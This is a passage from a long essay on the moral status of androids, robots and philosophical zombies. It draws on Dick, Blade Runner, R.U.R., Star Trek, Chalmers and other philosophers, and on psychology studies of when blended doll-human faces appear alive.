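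A third defence is that a being without empathy has nothing to hold it back from killing. This is a reason to be careful, and perhaps to confine someone who has proved dangerous, but it does not justify killing a person for a trait that many harmless people share. The defence may still explain the rule's appeal, since Piazza and colleagues found that people attribute less moral standing to animals with a harmful disposition.

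All three defences are about how a being will treat others, which is a question about moral agents. Whether it is a moral patient depends on whether things can go badly for it, and Deckard's questions don't test whether the suspect can be hurt. Sharing another's pain requires the ability to feel, but the reverse isn't true. A cat can suffer without caring whether the mouse does, so a defender can't infer from a suspect's lack of feeling for others that it probably has no feelings at all.

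Critics suggest the rule survives because it is useful. Sims thinks humans withhold empathy from androids because extending it would make slavery morally awkward, and describes this as dehumanization. According to Galvan, the government promotes Mercerism and its doctrine of empathy to keep citizens isolated and obedient. The United Nations and the police do endorse the religion in the novel, but the character who accuses it of enabling political control is Buster Friendly, a television host who is secretly an android and has his own reasons to discredit it. Sims's explanation is more convincing because it assumes only that owners want to keep their servants and doesn't require a conspiracy.

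### Deckard's sympathy for his targets

When Deckard tells Luba Luft that an android doesn't care what happens to another android, she replies that he must be one himself, since he kills them for a living. Her inference is invalid, because humans might also be indifferent to androids. But the remark unsettles him, and after her death he asks Resch whether androids have souls. He then tests himself with a question about killing a female android, and the dials show that he feels empathy.

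Resch tells Deckard that he feels sympathy for the android Luba Luft simply because he wanted to sleep with her. The explanation is crude, but Deckard's sympathy does begin with female androids who are attractive or gifted. His sympathy is therefore a poor guide to who deserves protection, since a plain android with no talent might suffer just as much.

Deckard's sympathy does not save any of the androids on his list. He sleeps with Rachael, who seduces bounty hunters to make them unable to go on killing androids, and then shoots the last three fugitives, including Pris, who has Rachael's face. He later says that "electric things have their lives, too", but he is talking about the electric toad, not the androids. Galvan argues that Deckard could learn to see humans and androids as one community only through the horror of having killed androids. If she is right, he learns this only after all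 six fugitives are dead.

The novel also shows an android losing protection without becoming any less humanlike. Luba Luft looks and behaves the same at her opera rehearsal as she does just before her death, but by then two bounty hunters have learned that she is an android. If real people judged as these hunters do, a known android could not earn protection by becoming more humanlike. Only experiments on robots that pass for human can show whether people judge this way.

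### The android as a way of behaving

Dick returned to the subject four years after the novel in a Vancouver speech, *The Android and The Human*. Walsh (1972), in the newspaper article *Science-fiction...comes of age*, described the speech's topic as the contrast between the authentic person and the reflex machine. Dick (1972) applies the word "android" to people. He thinks people become androids when they let others use them as a means, or when others manipulate them into being used this way without their knowledge. The signs are obedience, predictability and an inability to make exceptions.

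Dick's example is a pigeon that inspects parts on an assembly line and gets a grain of corn for each faulty one it rejects. If no faulty parts came along, Dick says that in its place he would cheat and reject a good one to avoid starving, whereas an android would rather go hungry. He also praises a girl who stole cases of Coca-Cola from a truck and later returned the empty bottles for the deposit. By this standard, the fugitives who defied their owners are less like androids than Deckard, who keeps killing on orders he has begun to doubt.

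This would be a dangerous way to decide whom to protect, and Dick's idea works better as a warning to people about themselves than as a test of others. He compares the android with the schizoid personality, which thinks its way through life instead of feeling, and says of one such man that his soul "is dead or never lived". If judgments like that determined who may be killed, the patients in Leningrad would be among the first to die. Dick does not argue for killing such people. He regards turning people into instruments as the greatest evil imaginable, and he believes that an agonising situation can instantly make someone human.

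In *Man, Android and Machine*, Dick (1975) later reserved the word "android" for cold things that try to pass themselves off as human. He excluded a sincere attempt to create a human being in a laboratory, so being artificial is not what makes something an android.

### What *Blade Runner* changes

Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) keeps the hunter, the test and the word "retirement", but calls the androids "replicants" and leaves out Deckard's wife and the religion of Mercerism. Without the religion, nobody explains why empathy should decide who lives, and the test is simply a way to detect replicants.

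The film's test is also less dependable, because replicants can develop emotions. Their makers expect this within a few years, so they have limited replicants' lives to four years. (The novel's androids also live about four years, but only because their makers cannot get the cells to renew themselves.) Rachael, who has someone else's memories and believes she is human, fails only after more than a hundred questions, when twenty or thirty are usually enough.

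The film's climax almost reverses the spider scene. Roy Batty, as the film spells his name, pulls Deckard to safety from the edge of a roof shortly before dying. Batty has murdered several people, including the man who designed him, but he spares a hunter who has killed two of his friends. The rescue is strong evidence against the premise that replicants cannot feel for others.

The novel does more than the film to challenge the premise that a being without empathy deserves no protection, because its androids torture a spider and may deserve protection anyway. Viewers of the film who decide that Batty deserved to live because he showed mercy are still making empathy the condition for protection.

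### Pain in *R.U.R.*

*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Capek, 1923), the play that introduced the word "robot", raises the question of pain. It is set in a factory that makes artificial workers from a substance that behaves like living matter. Here too, appearance does not reliably distinguish robots from humans. Helena Glory, who has come to campaign for the robots, mistakes a robot typist called Sulla for a young woman and then mistakes the human managers for robots.

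The general manager, Domin, tries to convince Helena by ordering another robot to take Sulla to the dissecting room and have her cut open. When Helena protests that this would kill Sulla, he replies, "You can't kill machines." Sulla does not object. She knows she would stop moving, but cannot tell whether she fears death. Domin reasons that robots have nothing to lose because they enjoy nothing and take no interest in life.

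The robots also feel almost no bodily pain, so they break their fingers in machinery without minding. Dr Gall, the head of the experimental department, is therefore developing pain nerves "for industrial reasons", though he admits they will make the robots less happy. If a being that can suffer is a moral patient, as Singer holds, Gall is about to turn equipment into moral patients in order to reduce damage. Robots sometimes throw down their work and gnash their teeth, which Helena considers a sign of a soul. The managers consider it a mechanical fault and send these robots to the stamping mill. None of Gall's colleagues asks whether they could still do this to robots that feel pain.

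Pain is a better criterion than empathy because it concerns what can happen to a being, not what the being might do to others. It protects babies, cats and patients with flattened affect. But it is hard to apply to a robot, because a nerve might make the robot pull its hand out of a machine by reflex, without the robot feeling anything.

The play ends with another threat of dissection. By then the robots have killed every human except Alquist, the company's builder. He tells two young robots, Primus and a woman also named Helena, that he will dissect one of them, and each offers to die in the other's place. He lets them both go. Their offers persuade him that they are more than machines, although Sulla's willingness to be cut open had seemed to prove that she was a machine.

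### Intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness in *Star Trek*

In "The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the scientist Bruce Maddox wants to take apart Data, an android officer, to learn how to build many more like him. Data refuses because he doubts that Maddox can do it safely. Starfleet, the space service, claims to own him, and a legal officer, Phillipa Louvois, holds a hearing to decide whether he may refuse. Commander Riker, arguing Starfleet's case, removes Data's hand and switches him off to show that he is a machine. Captain Picard answers that humans are machines too, of a different type, and that parents do not own the children they make.

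Maddox gives three criteria for a sentient being: intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. He concedes that Data is intelligent because Data can learn and cope with new situations. Data demonstrates self-awareness by explaining that the hearing will decide his rights and perhaps his life. Nobody can show whether he is conscious. Picard warns that a wrong ruling may condemn thousands of future androids to slavery. Louvois rules that Data is not property and has the right to choose, although she does not know whether he has a soul.

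Data says that he has no emotions, so he would probably fail the Voigt-Kampff test. The two verdicts differ partly because they use different criteria and partly because they place the burden of proof differently. Louvois protects Data because she cannot rule out that he is conscious, while Deckard's employers protect a suspect only if the test shows that the suspect has empathy. Her approach seems wiser when the harm is irreversible and sparing the android requires little sacrifice, as in Data's case. It would be harder to apply to an android that had murdered its owner.

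Her ruling still doesn't provide a rule for everyone, since a baby does not meet Maddox's first two criteria. The capacities that matter in these stories come apart in both living and artificial beings:

| Being | Feels for others | Feels pain | Intelligent and self-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby | Hardly | Yes | Not yet |
| Cat | Not for its prey | Yes | Only partly |
| Luba Luft | Disputed | Apparently | Yes |
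| Sulla | No sign of it | Hardly | Intelligent, but perhaps not self-aware |
| Data | Not by his own account | No sign of it | Yes |

The baby would go unprotected if protection required all these capacities, but if any one of them were enough, Data's intelligence and self-awareness would protect him even if he felt nothing. Whether those two are enough depends on what difference consciousness makes, and nobody at the hearing knows how to detect consciousness.

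## The philosopher's zombie: a perfect copy that feels nothing

Nobody at Data's hearing could tell whether he was conscious. The philosophical zombie, a being in a well-known thought experiment, lacks phenomenal consciousness by definition, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one. Yet it matches a human in every observable way, so it goes to work, complains of toothache and cries at funerals.

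If people owe this zombie nothing for its own sake, no degree of observable likeness can be the threshold at which a being becomes a moral patient. People would still protect the zombie as they protect one another, because they could not tell it from anyone else.

### Kirk, Chalmers and materialism

The British philosopher Robert Kirk brought zombies into philosophy in 1974 as an objection to materialism, the view that the mind is entirely physical. He later concluded that zombies are impossible. David Chalmers made them famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), where he imagines a twin who is identical to him molecule for molecule. The twin says everything Chalmers says, including that it is conscious.

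Chalmers argues that zombies are conceivable, since their description contains no contradiction, and that anything conceivable in this way is possible, at least in a universe with different laws of nature. If a physical copy of a human could lack consciousness, then consciousness must be something more than the physical facts. Materialists deny either that zombies are really conceivable or that conceivability shows possibility. Chalmers does not believe zombies exist, because he thinks the laws of nature in this universe guarantee that a physical copy of a human would be conscious.

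The moral question does not depend on who is right in that dispute. *Reality+* (Chalmers, 2022) invites readers who cannot imagine an unconscious physical duplicate to imagine a silicon version of a human instead, or whatever unconscious thing comes closest. Such a substitute is somewhat less like a human. A surgeon could tell silicon from flesh, so the substitute may match a human only in its behaviour.

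### The argument that people owe it nothing

The argument that killing a zombie wrongs no one is simpler for the philosophical zombie than for the film zombie. Nobody has died and left the body behind, the zombie attacks no one, and it feels nothing by definition. The only premise left to dispute is that things can go well or badly only for a being with phenomenal consciousness. If that is true, people owe the zombie nothing directly, though killing it might still wrong a conscious wife who loves it.

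Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics without sentience*, rejects that premise but explains its appeal with the example of surgery. An anaesthetised patient's brain may still enter states that resemble pain in every way except that they are not felt. People who are sure the patient feels nothing will probably not worry about those states.

### One human against five zombies

Chalmers tests the premise with a runaway trolley. If the driver does nothing, the trolley will kill one conscious human on the track ahead. If the driver switches tracks, it will kill five philosophical zombies. When Chalmers polled people, most said the driver should switch and kill the zombies, while a small minority thought zombies count as much as humans.

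In a later paper, *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers varies the numbers to find out how much consciousness matters. He sets aside any use the zombies might be to conscious beings.

| Choice | Chalmers's judgment | What it suggests if correct |
|---|---|---|
| One human or one zombie | Save the human (strong) | Consciousness counts for something |
| One human or five zombies | Save the human (weaker) | Zombies lack full moral status |
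| One chicken or a planet of zombies | Unclear | Saving the chicken would suggest that zombies have no moral status |

The chicken is conscious but has very little in common with a human, while the zombies resemble humans completely. Anyone who saves the chicken therefore gives observable likeness no weight. Chalmers finds that people disagree widely about this choice. He says that in practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, he thinks it is reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead of one chicken.

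The same reasoning makes the choice between one human and five zombies harder than it looks. Suppose a zombie either matters as much as a human or doesn't matter at all. If the probability that it matters is one in five, killing five zombies is as bad in expectation as killing one human. Someone who wants to minimise the expected loss should therefore kill the zombies only if they are more than 80 per cent sure that zombies don't matter.

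Chalmers gives no figures for his polls, and respondents may find it difficult to imagine beings that plead and scream exactly as humans do and still assume that none of them is suffering. Some may have pictured something duller and more mechanical than a perfect copy. The polls are therefore better evidence that people think consciousness matters than that they would let five such beings die.

In *Reality+*, Chalmers held that a being with no capacity for consciousness, now or ever, has no moral status. He has also become less certain, and in the later paper he is still inclined to agree but calls his views on zombies unsettled. Zombies arguably have intelligence, rationality and agency, which might give them some moral status without consciousness. He adds that some people grant trees some moral status, and if a tree can have it, presumably a zombie can too.

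### Vulcans, who are conscious but feel no pleasure or pain

Singer's criterion, the capacity for suffering or enjoyment, excludes both zombies and what Chalmers calls philosophical Vulcans, imaginary beings inspired by the unemotional Mr Spock in *Star Trek*. A philosophical Vulcan sees, hears and thinks consciously but feels no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. It may still want to advance science or help the people around it, because it judges these goals to be important.

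No known human fully fits this definition, though some fit part of it. Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who doesn't feel pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness. She has plenty of positive experiences, so she meets only half of the definition.

Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's travel, and wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one human. If he is right, what people owe a being for its own sake does not depend on its ability to suffer. In *Reality+*, he goes further and imagines a Vulcan that doesn't care whether it lives or dies. He thinks killing this one would be monstrous too.

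Chalmers supports these judgments by considering humans whose pleasures and pains are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why removing the last trace of feeling should make such a difference. If they matter much less, then people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wide one, which he finds equally monstrous. This is an argument against placing a threshold where pleasure and pain begin.

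Chalmers faces a similar argument. The philosopher Declan Smithies (2025) describes a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. It is conscious, but Smithies denies that it has moral status, since nothing can make its life better or worse. If Chalmers thinks it does have moral status, he must explain why occasionally experiencing brightness ranks it above a zombie that can write novels. Chalmers is unsure about the blob, but he tentatively suggests that any consciousness gives a being partial moral status and that conscious thought gives it full moral status. The blob would then still rank above the zombie, which seems hard to believe.

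Smithies also thinks singling out pleasure and pain better explains why consciousness matters. If a good life consists of pleasant experiences, for example, then only a conscious being can have a good life. Chalmers cannot give this explanation for Vulcans, who feel no pleasure. He could say that Vulcans matter because they have goals, but zombies seem to have goals too, at least if having a goal means believing something is important and acting to bring it about.

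Chalmers replies that goals give moral status to a conscious being but perhaps not to an unconscious one. He speculates that this is because things are meaningful only to a conscious being, so only such a being can find anything valuable. On this view, a zombie scientist could work for years on a cure, but success would mean nothing to it. This expresses the intuition well, but it will probably not persuade someone who thinks that achieving a goal is good in itself. One commenter on the LessWrong post *would you kill a vulcan to save a shrimp* thought that destroying a planet of sophisticated beings without experience would be as monstrous as destroying a planet of Vulcans.

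### Doubts about consciousness as the dividing line

Some philosophers reject the idea that a being must be conscious to have moral standing. Levy (2020), in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, argues that mental states that may lack any felt quality can provide much of the basis for moral standing. The philosophical zombie has every such state that a human has, so on this view people might owe it a great deal. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* notes that if a thin kind of desire is enough for moral standing, some AI systems may already qualify.

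Kammerer attacks the special importance of consciousness directly. He assumes that materialism is true and offers two arguments.

The argument from indeterminacy assumes that human consciousness is some brain process, such as the broadcasting of information across many parts of the brain. Introspection doesn't reveal which features of that process are essential, and other species have processes that resemble it only in some respects. According to Kammerer, there is sometimes no fact about whether the resemblance is close enough for the animal's process to count as consciousness, so even someone who knew everything about both brains couldn't find the answer. People have to decide whether to use the word. But a decision about a word cannot settle what people owe to an animal, so consciousness cannot be what separates the beings that matter from those that don't.

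The argument from justification challenges the evidence that consciousness matters. People are confident that pain is bad because they can attend to their own pain and apparently see that it is bad. But if materialism is true, introspection misrepresents pain, because pain seems to be more than a material process. Introspection then becomes less trustworthy about the value of pain too. Kammerer thinks this either removes the justification for giving consciousness special importance or leaves it much weaker than people suppose.

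The argument from justification has a gap, because people can be wrong about what pain is made of and still be right that it is bad, as they were right that water quenches thirst before anyone knew its chemistry. Kammerer anticipates this kind of reply but thinks its defenders must show why introspection is reliable about value in particular. The argument from indeterminacy depends on the assumption that moral status cannot itself have unclear boundaries. That is questionable, since people accept that adulthood has unclear boundaries and still base important decisions on it. Leonard Dung (2024) defended the importance of consciousness against both arguments, and Kammerer replied in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* that the defence has three flaws.

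Kammerer is a materialist. If consciousness is a brain process, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human would also be conscious, so it wouldn't be a zombie. Kammerer favours a different materialist view, strong illusionism, which holds that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. If that is true, every human already lacks it, and the argument that people owe zombies nothing would imply that they owe one another nothing. An illusionist who thinks murder wrongs the victim therefore has to reject the argument.

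Chalmers can escape both arguments because he isn't a materialist, as Kammerer acknowledges. Materialists, however, should hesitate before using the zombie to draw a moral boundary. Kammerer also warns against replacing consciousness with some other property that divides all beings into those that matter and those that don't. If he is right, there may be no threshold of moral status, whether based on human likeness or anything else.

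### Ethical behaviourism

Danaher (2019), in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, accepts that consciousness may be what ultimately gives a being moral status, but denies that anyone can observe it directly. People infer it in others from what they can observe. He therefore argues for "ethical behaviourism", the view that if a being consistently behaves much like one that has moral status, people should grant it the same status. He counts brain activity as behaviour, because researchers learn which activity accompanies pleasure only by asking people what they feel.

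On Danaher's view, even if only conscious beings have moral status, people should treat a philosophical zombie as they would any human, since they would have no evidence that it is different. When a reviewer asked about a zombie confirmed to lack consciousness, Danaher replied that such confirmation is impossible because no evidence could outweigh the zombie's behaviour.

Chalmers and Danaher therefore disagree less than they appear to. Chalmers asks what people would owe a zombie if they somehow knew that it felt nothing, while Danaher asks how they should treat a being when they can only go by what they observe. Someone could consistently choose to save the human over five known zombies and still insist on treating every being that appears human as a human.

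The strongest challenge to ethical behaviourism is that behaviour is better evidence of feeling in some beings than in others. Danaher discusses Michael Hauskeller's argument that a robot's affectionate behaviour reveals nothing morally significant if its makers programmed it to behave that way. Danaher answers that evolution also shaped human behaviour, and that nobody would deny a baby moral status just because engineers had designed its genes. He also imagines a woman who learns that her husband of twenty years comes from the Andromeda galaxy and has a silicon-based body. Danaher thinks it would be cruel to stop treating the husband as a moral patient.

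These replies show that an unusual origin does not rule out moral status, but they don't show that origin is irrelevant as evidence. If engineers train a robot to cry out because owners handle such robots more gently, the cry has an explanation that does not involve pain. The Andromedan's behaviour needs some other explanation, and feeling is a good candidate. Danaher accepts that a performance can mislead, but says that only further behaviour can expose the fake. For example, a friend who limps into the office and then sprints down the street was probably faking.

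A perfect physical copy of a human would be the easiest case for ethical behaviourism. Its body and brain would provide the same evidence of feeling as any other human's, so nobody would have a reason to treat it differently. A robot that only acts like a human provides less of this evidence. Survey participants who deny consciousness even to robots indistinguishable from people may be responding to this difference, or they may be prejudiced against machines.

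### No relevant difference

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that some possible artificial beings deserve moral consideration similar to that of humans. Its first premise is that two beings deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if some relevant difference between them explains why. Its second is that some possible artificial beings do not differ from humans in any relevant respect.

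The argument then depends on which differences are relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties count directly. Silicon, metal or an odd shape matters only if it affects how a being thinks, feels or relates to others. Because they count conscious experience as a psychological property, their argument does not protect the philosophical zombie. Someone could cite its lack of experience as a relevant difference to justify treating it worse than a human.

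Another argument from Schwitzgebel and Garza involves a case closer to the zombie. If surgeons replace a small part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that makes the same contribution to her psychology, she keeps her rights. If they repeat this until nothing natural remains, she should still have those rights. The argument assumes that her experience survives each replacement. A critic could say that her experience fades along the way while her behaviour stays the same, leaving a zombie at the end.

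In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious just as the original is, so killing five simulated people to save one ordinary human would be wrong. He thinks moral status depends on consciousness, which comes with the right sort of likeness to humans. He would therefore count very humanlike artificial beings as moral patients, even though he doubts that zombies are.

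David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, objected to the no-relevant-difference argument in his book *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023). More broadly, he objects to tying moral status to a being's properties because nobody agrees which property matters or can verify that another being has it. In reply, Schwitzgebel (2023) points out that people can know that skin colour and sex do not ground moral status without knowing what does. This answer works well for skin colour, but the zombie differs from humans in a property whose moral relevance people dispute.

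### Status that comes from relationships

Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher of technology, both take the social-relational approach to moral status. Coeckelbergh's *Growing Moral Relations* (2012) argues that moral status arises within relationships that language, habit and culture have already shaped. Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who thought that another person's face makes a demand on us before we know anything about them.

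On this approach, a philosophical zombie can have everything that gives a human moral status. It can be somebody's father or neighbour, and meeting it face to face creates the same obligation as meeting a human. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* groups this approach with ethical behaviourism as the most promising forms of "minimalism", because both appear to give robots moral status without first settling whether they are conscious.

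But the relational approach makes the zombie's standing depend on its circumstances. Suppose a machine produces two identical zombies, and one joins a family while the other wakes alone on an island. If their different relationships give them different moral status, the island zombie could become a moral patient merely because a sailor lands and befriends it. A human castaway surely has moral status before any sailor arrives. A relational philosopher might reply that humanity already has a relationship with every castaway, but then it has the same relationship with the island zombie, which looks just as human.

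Humans in a relationship with a zombie may also be mistaken about what the relationship is. A husband who learned that his wife had never felt anything for him would probably think he had lost more than a belief about her. Danaher quotes Nyholm and Frank, who argue in a discussion of love between humans and robots that what goes on inside matters greatly. But the husband's sense of loss doesn't show that it would be permissible to hurt her.

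### Kant and the habit of cruelty

Immanuel Kant offers a reason to protect beings to which people have no duties. He thought people have no duties to animals because animals cannot reason. But he argued that a man who shoots his faithful old dog because it can no longer work damages his own capacity for kindness, which he needs in dealing with people. Philosophers call the duty to spare the dog an indirect duty, because it concerns the dog but the man owes it to himself or to other humans.

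Jacquette worries that killing film zombies would harden people to violence. The same worry is more plausible for philosophical zombies, because a killer can learn to tell rotting corpses from living people but can't tell a perfect copy from a human by observation. Even if an infallible list identified every zombie, the killer would have to ignore screams exactly like those of a human victim. No thought experiment can show whether this would make the killer crueller to humans, because that is a psychological question.

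You On AI's *The Garland Test*, which discusses a 2025 essay by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, applies similar reasoning to machines that strongly seem conscious. Casual brutality towards them might make people callous, but granting full moral status to machines that are not conscious would waste concern on things that cannot benefit from it. An indirect duty partly avoids this waste, because it can forbid torturing a zombie for fun without requiring anyone to let a human die for its sake.

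Kant might have treated the philosophical zombie differently from the dog. In his view, people must respect one another because they can reason and govern themselves by moral principles. A zombie gives reasons, keeps promises and criticises its own conduct. If this counts as reasoning, a Kantian may owe the zombie direct respect even though it feels nothing. If reasoning requires consciousness, the zombie only appears to reason, and the Kantian has only the indirect duty.

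### Cavell's automaton

Stanley Cavell, an American philosopher, approaches the problem through a story in *The Claim of Reason* (1979). The narrator is walking in a craftsman's garden with the craftsman and his friend. The craftsman reveals that the friend is an automaton and shows the narrator the mechanism inside. Over time he improves the automaton until the narrator can hardly tell it from a person.

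One day the craftsman approaches the automaton with a knife to open it again. It jumps up, struggles and protests that it hurts and that it has had enough. The craftsman assures the narrator that he designed it to struggle and say these things, then raises the knife once more. The narrator wonders whether to intervene, and on whose behalf.

The narrator admires the craftsman more with each improvement in the automaton's looks and movements, but his attitude changes when the automaton resists. Opening it had seemed like lifting the back off a watch until the protest made it look like something happening to somebody. If the story has a threshold, it is one kind of behaviour, an apparent refusal, which comes well after the likeness has become impressive.

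The craftsman's assurance does not restore the narrator's earlier attitude. Humans also have a built-in tendency to struggle and cry out, so the automaton's designed responses don't prove that it feels nothing. The narrator could look inside again, inspect every part, and still not know whether the knife hurt it, because no mechanism or organ is itself a feeling.

Cavell argues more broadly that living with other people requires acknowledging them as well as knowing facts about them. Acknowledging someone's pain means responding to it as something that makes a claim on oneself, and a person can know that someone is suffering without doing this. O'Connor (2024), in *In the Craftsman's Garden*, uses the story to ask when anyone may treat a machine's "please stop" as meaning less than it normally does. She suggests that there may be no good reason to ignore such a refusal when a machine makes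 people wonder what is inside it.

The story convincingly describes how people respond, though they don't always need to see resistance before they object. In *R.U.R.*, Helena objects to the dissection of Sulla, who doesn't resist at all. The story is a less reliable guide to what people owe artificial beings. A toymaker could fit a simple doll with a recording that begs for mercy, and a philosophical Vulcan that did not mind dying would not resist, although Chalmers thinks killing it would be monstrous.

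The narrator can at least be as cautious as Louvois was with Data, since stopping the knife would deprive the craftsman only of a demonstration. *The Full Rights Dilemma* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) considers AI systems that may be persons or may fall far short of personhood. Giving them full rights risks sacrificing human interests for beings with no interests worth the sacrifice, while refusing risks seriously wronging persons.

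## Faces between doll and human: the point at which people see a mind

Cavell's narrator watches an automaton become more lifelike with each improvement. Psychologists can create a similar series by digitally blending a photograph of a doll with one of a person in small steps. They then ask viewers which blends look alive. Each viewer judges many faces so that the researchers can locate a threshold. These studies measure whether people see life or a mind in a face, which may or may not affect how they would treat a being with that face.

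### Where a face begins to look alive

Looser and Wheatley (2010), in *The Tipping Point of Animacy*, matched twenty faces of dolls and statues with photographs of similar-looking people and used software to blend each pair in a series of equal steps. Sixty Dartmouth College students saw eleven faces from each series, including the two originals, and rated how alive each face looked on a seven-point scale.

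On average, the ratings reached the middle of the scale when a face was 64 per cent human. This is the even-odds point, at which a face is as likely to look alive as not. It would have been 50 per cent if faces looked more alive in exact proportion to their human share. The students also scrolled through each series in steps of 2 per cent and picked the first face on the living side of the boundary. Their choices averaged 67 per cent human, close to the result from the ratings. When 27 other people rated the faces in a later experiment, the even-odds point was 69 per cent.

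These percentages depend partly on the dolls. Another 46 people rated how realistic each doll or statue looked, and the boundary was closer to the human end when the doll was less realistic (a correlation of −0.6). This makes sense, because a face halfway between a crude doll and a person looks less human than one halfway between a good waxwork and that person. The percentage measures how much of the photograph is in the blend, which is only a rough guide to how human the blend looks. With different dolls, the boundary might have been at 60 or 70 per cent.

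### How steep the change is

To find each student's even-odds point, Looser and Wheatley fitted an S-shaped curve called a cumulative normal to the ratings, which they had converted to a scale from 0 (lifeless) to 1 (alive):

rating = Φ((x − μ) / σ)

Here x is the human share of the face, μ is the even-odds point and σ is the width of the curve. Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. The smaller the width, the more steeply the ratings rise around the even-odds point.

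Suppose the even-odds point is 64 per cent and the width is 10 percentage points. A face that is 74 per cent human is one width above that point, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so its rating is 84 per cent of the way from lifeless to alive. The table compares this curve with a wider one. Both widths are invented for illustration.

| Human share of the face | 44% | 54% | 64% | 74% | 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
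| Rating if the width is 10 points | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| Rating if the width is 25 points | 21% | 34% | 50% | 66% | 79% |

Both curves reach even odds at 64 per cent, but only the one that changes over a narrow range looks much like a threshold. The even-odds point therefore shows where a change is centred, but not how sudden it is.

Looser and Wheatley report a standard deviation of 0.07 for the even-odds point. This measures how much the point varied between students, not the width of the transition from lifeless to alive in each student's judgements. If the students' even-odds points followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of them were between 57 and 71 per cent. With the same even-odds points, the standard deviation would be the same whether each student switched abruptly or gradually.

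Better evidence of a sharp boundary comes from an experiment in which 25 people saw two faces from the same series, one after the other for half a second each, and judged whether they were identical. Faces that differed were always 18 percentage points apart. If people sort faces into living and lifeless, they should notice a difference more easily when the two faces fall on opposite sides of the boundary. This effect, called categorical perception, also occurs with rainbows, where people see separate bands of colour although the wavelength changes continuously.

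The results fitted this prediction. On a measure where 0 means that people cannot tell the faces apart, sensitivity was 0.78 for pairs that straddled the boundary, 0.43 for pairs at the human end of the series and 0.27 for pairs at the doll end. Blending can blur a face, so Looser and Wheatley also tested a pair with the same amount of blending in the opposite proportions (around 36 per cent human for a boundary at 64 per cent). Sensitivity there was only 0.46, so blurring cannot explain the result.

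People could still tell some faces apart on the same side of the boundary. The change seems to be more like a steep part of a slope than a sudden jump. Of the three possible shapes for the relation with likeness, it is still much closer to a threshold than to a steady slope.

### Minds, eyes and pleasantness

Two months after the first experiment, 29 of the students returned to rate the same faces on whether each could form a plan, could feel pain and had a mind, and Looser and Wheatley used the answers of 25. All three ratings closely followed the earlier ratings of life (correlations between 0.92 and 0.96), and their even-odds points did not differ significantly from the one for life.

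In Gray and colleagues' survey of mind perception, by contrast, people judged the capacity to feel separately from the capacity to plan. They saw a baby, for example, as able to feel but much less able to plan. A still photograph of an adult face gives viewers little reason to separate the two capacities. The students may have decided whether they were looking at a person and answered all the questions accordingly. If so, the blends show where people begin to see a person, but they can't show which part of a person's mind matters to the viewer.

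The eyes were especially important. Looser and Wheatley cropped the faces to show only an eye, the mouth, the nose or a patch of skin, and asked 27 people how alive each fragment looked. Ratings of the eye accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in ratings of the whole face, and the mouth added another 5 per cent. These figures may exaggerate the gap, because any variation that both the eye and the mouth could explain was counted towards the eye. The mouth alone would have accounted for about 66 per cent. No fragment looked convincingly alive, even when it came from an unaltered photograph of a person.

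The students also rated how pleasant the faces were, and these ratings rose in an almost straight line as the faces became more human. The dolls scored lowest, at 2.14 out of 7, and faces that were 90 per cent human scored highest, at 3.88. The ratings did not show the dip near the boundary that Mori's hypothesis predicts, although several participants remarked that some of the blends were creepy. One possible reason is that blending changes every feature at the same rate, so it never puts fully human eyes in a plastic face. Mismatches like that may be why some androids disturb people.

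### Whose minds people see first

The boundary also depends on whether the viewer and the face belong to the same group. Hackel, Looser and Van Bavel describe three experiments from 2014 in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). They showed people similar blends and told them that some faces came from models in their own group and others from models in another group. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned participants to arbitrary groups with no history or shared interests. Participants saw a mind in a face from the other group only once it was 67 per cent human, compared with 63 per cent for a face from their own group.

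*Democrats, republicans see each other as mindless* (Devitt, 2014) reports that the researchers then tested real groups. Students at New York University (NYU) saw the name and logo of either NYU or Boston University before each face. Those who identified strongly with NYU required a more human face before they saw a mind in a supposed Boston University student. For the final experiment, the researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans online in May 2012, during a presidential campaign. Strong supporters of either party again set a higher threshold for the other side, but people who considered the other party a threat set a lower one.

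Hackel and his colleagues suggest that people look harder for a mind in someone whose plans might hurt them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for group bias, because the participants judged the threat after rating the faces, and the researchers did not vary how threatening either party seemed. The suggestion is still plausible, and it implies that seeing a mind needn't lead to kindness. A soldier, for example, wants to know what his enemy intends so that he can defeat him. Piazza and colleagues also found that people attribute less moral standing to harmful animals, which is a further reason to doubt that a threatening being gains protection when people notice its mind.

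The boundary may also be lower for people who want more social connection. *Social Connection Modulates Perceptions of Animacy* (Powers, Worsham and colleagues, 2014) used Looser and Wheatley's blends but asked students to sort each face as animate or inanimate. On average, the 29 students in the analysis began to see life consistently when a face was 68.9 per cent human. This threshold is slightly stricter than the point at which a face is equally likely to be judged animate or inanimate, because the researchers fitted a different curve and took the threshold from slightly above its middle. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about wanting acceptance and company tended to have lower thresholds (a correlation of −0.37), but with so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from strong to almost zero.

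A second experiment tested whether loneliness causes the shift. Forty-two students completed a personality test and received randomly assigned false results. Those told they would end up isolated saw life in faces once they were 66.1 per cent human, compared with 73.2 per cent for those told they could expect lasting relationships. Powers and colleagues conclude that disconnected people lower their standards to find more potential companions.

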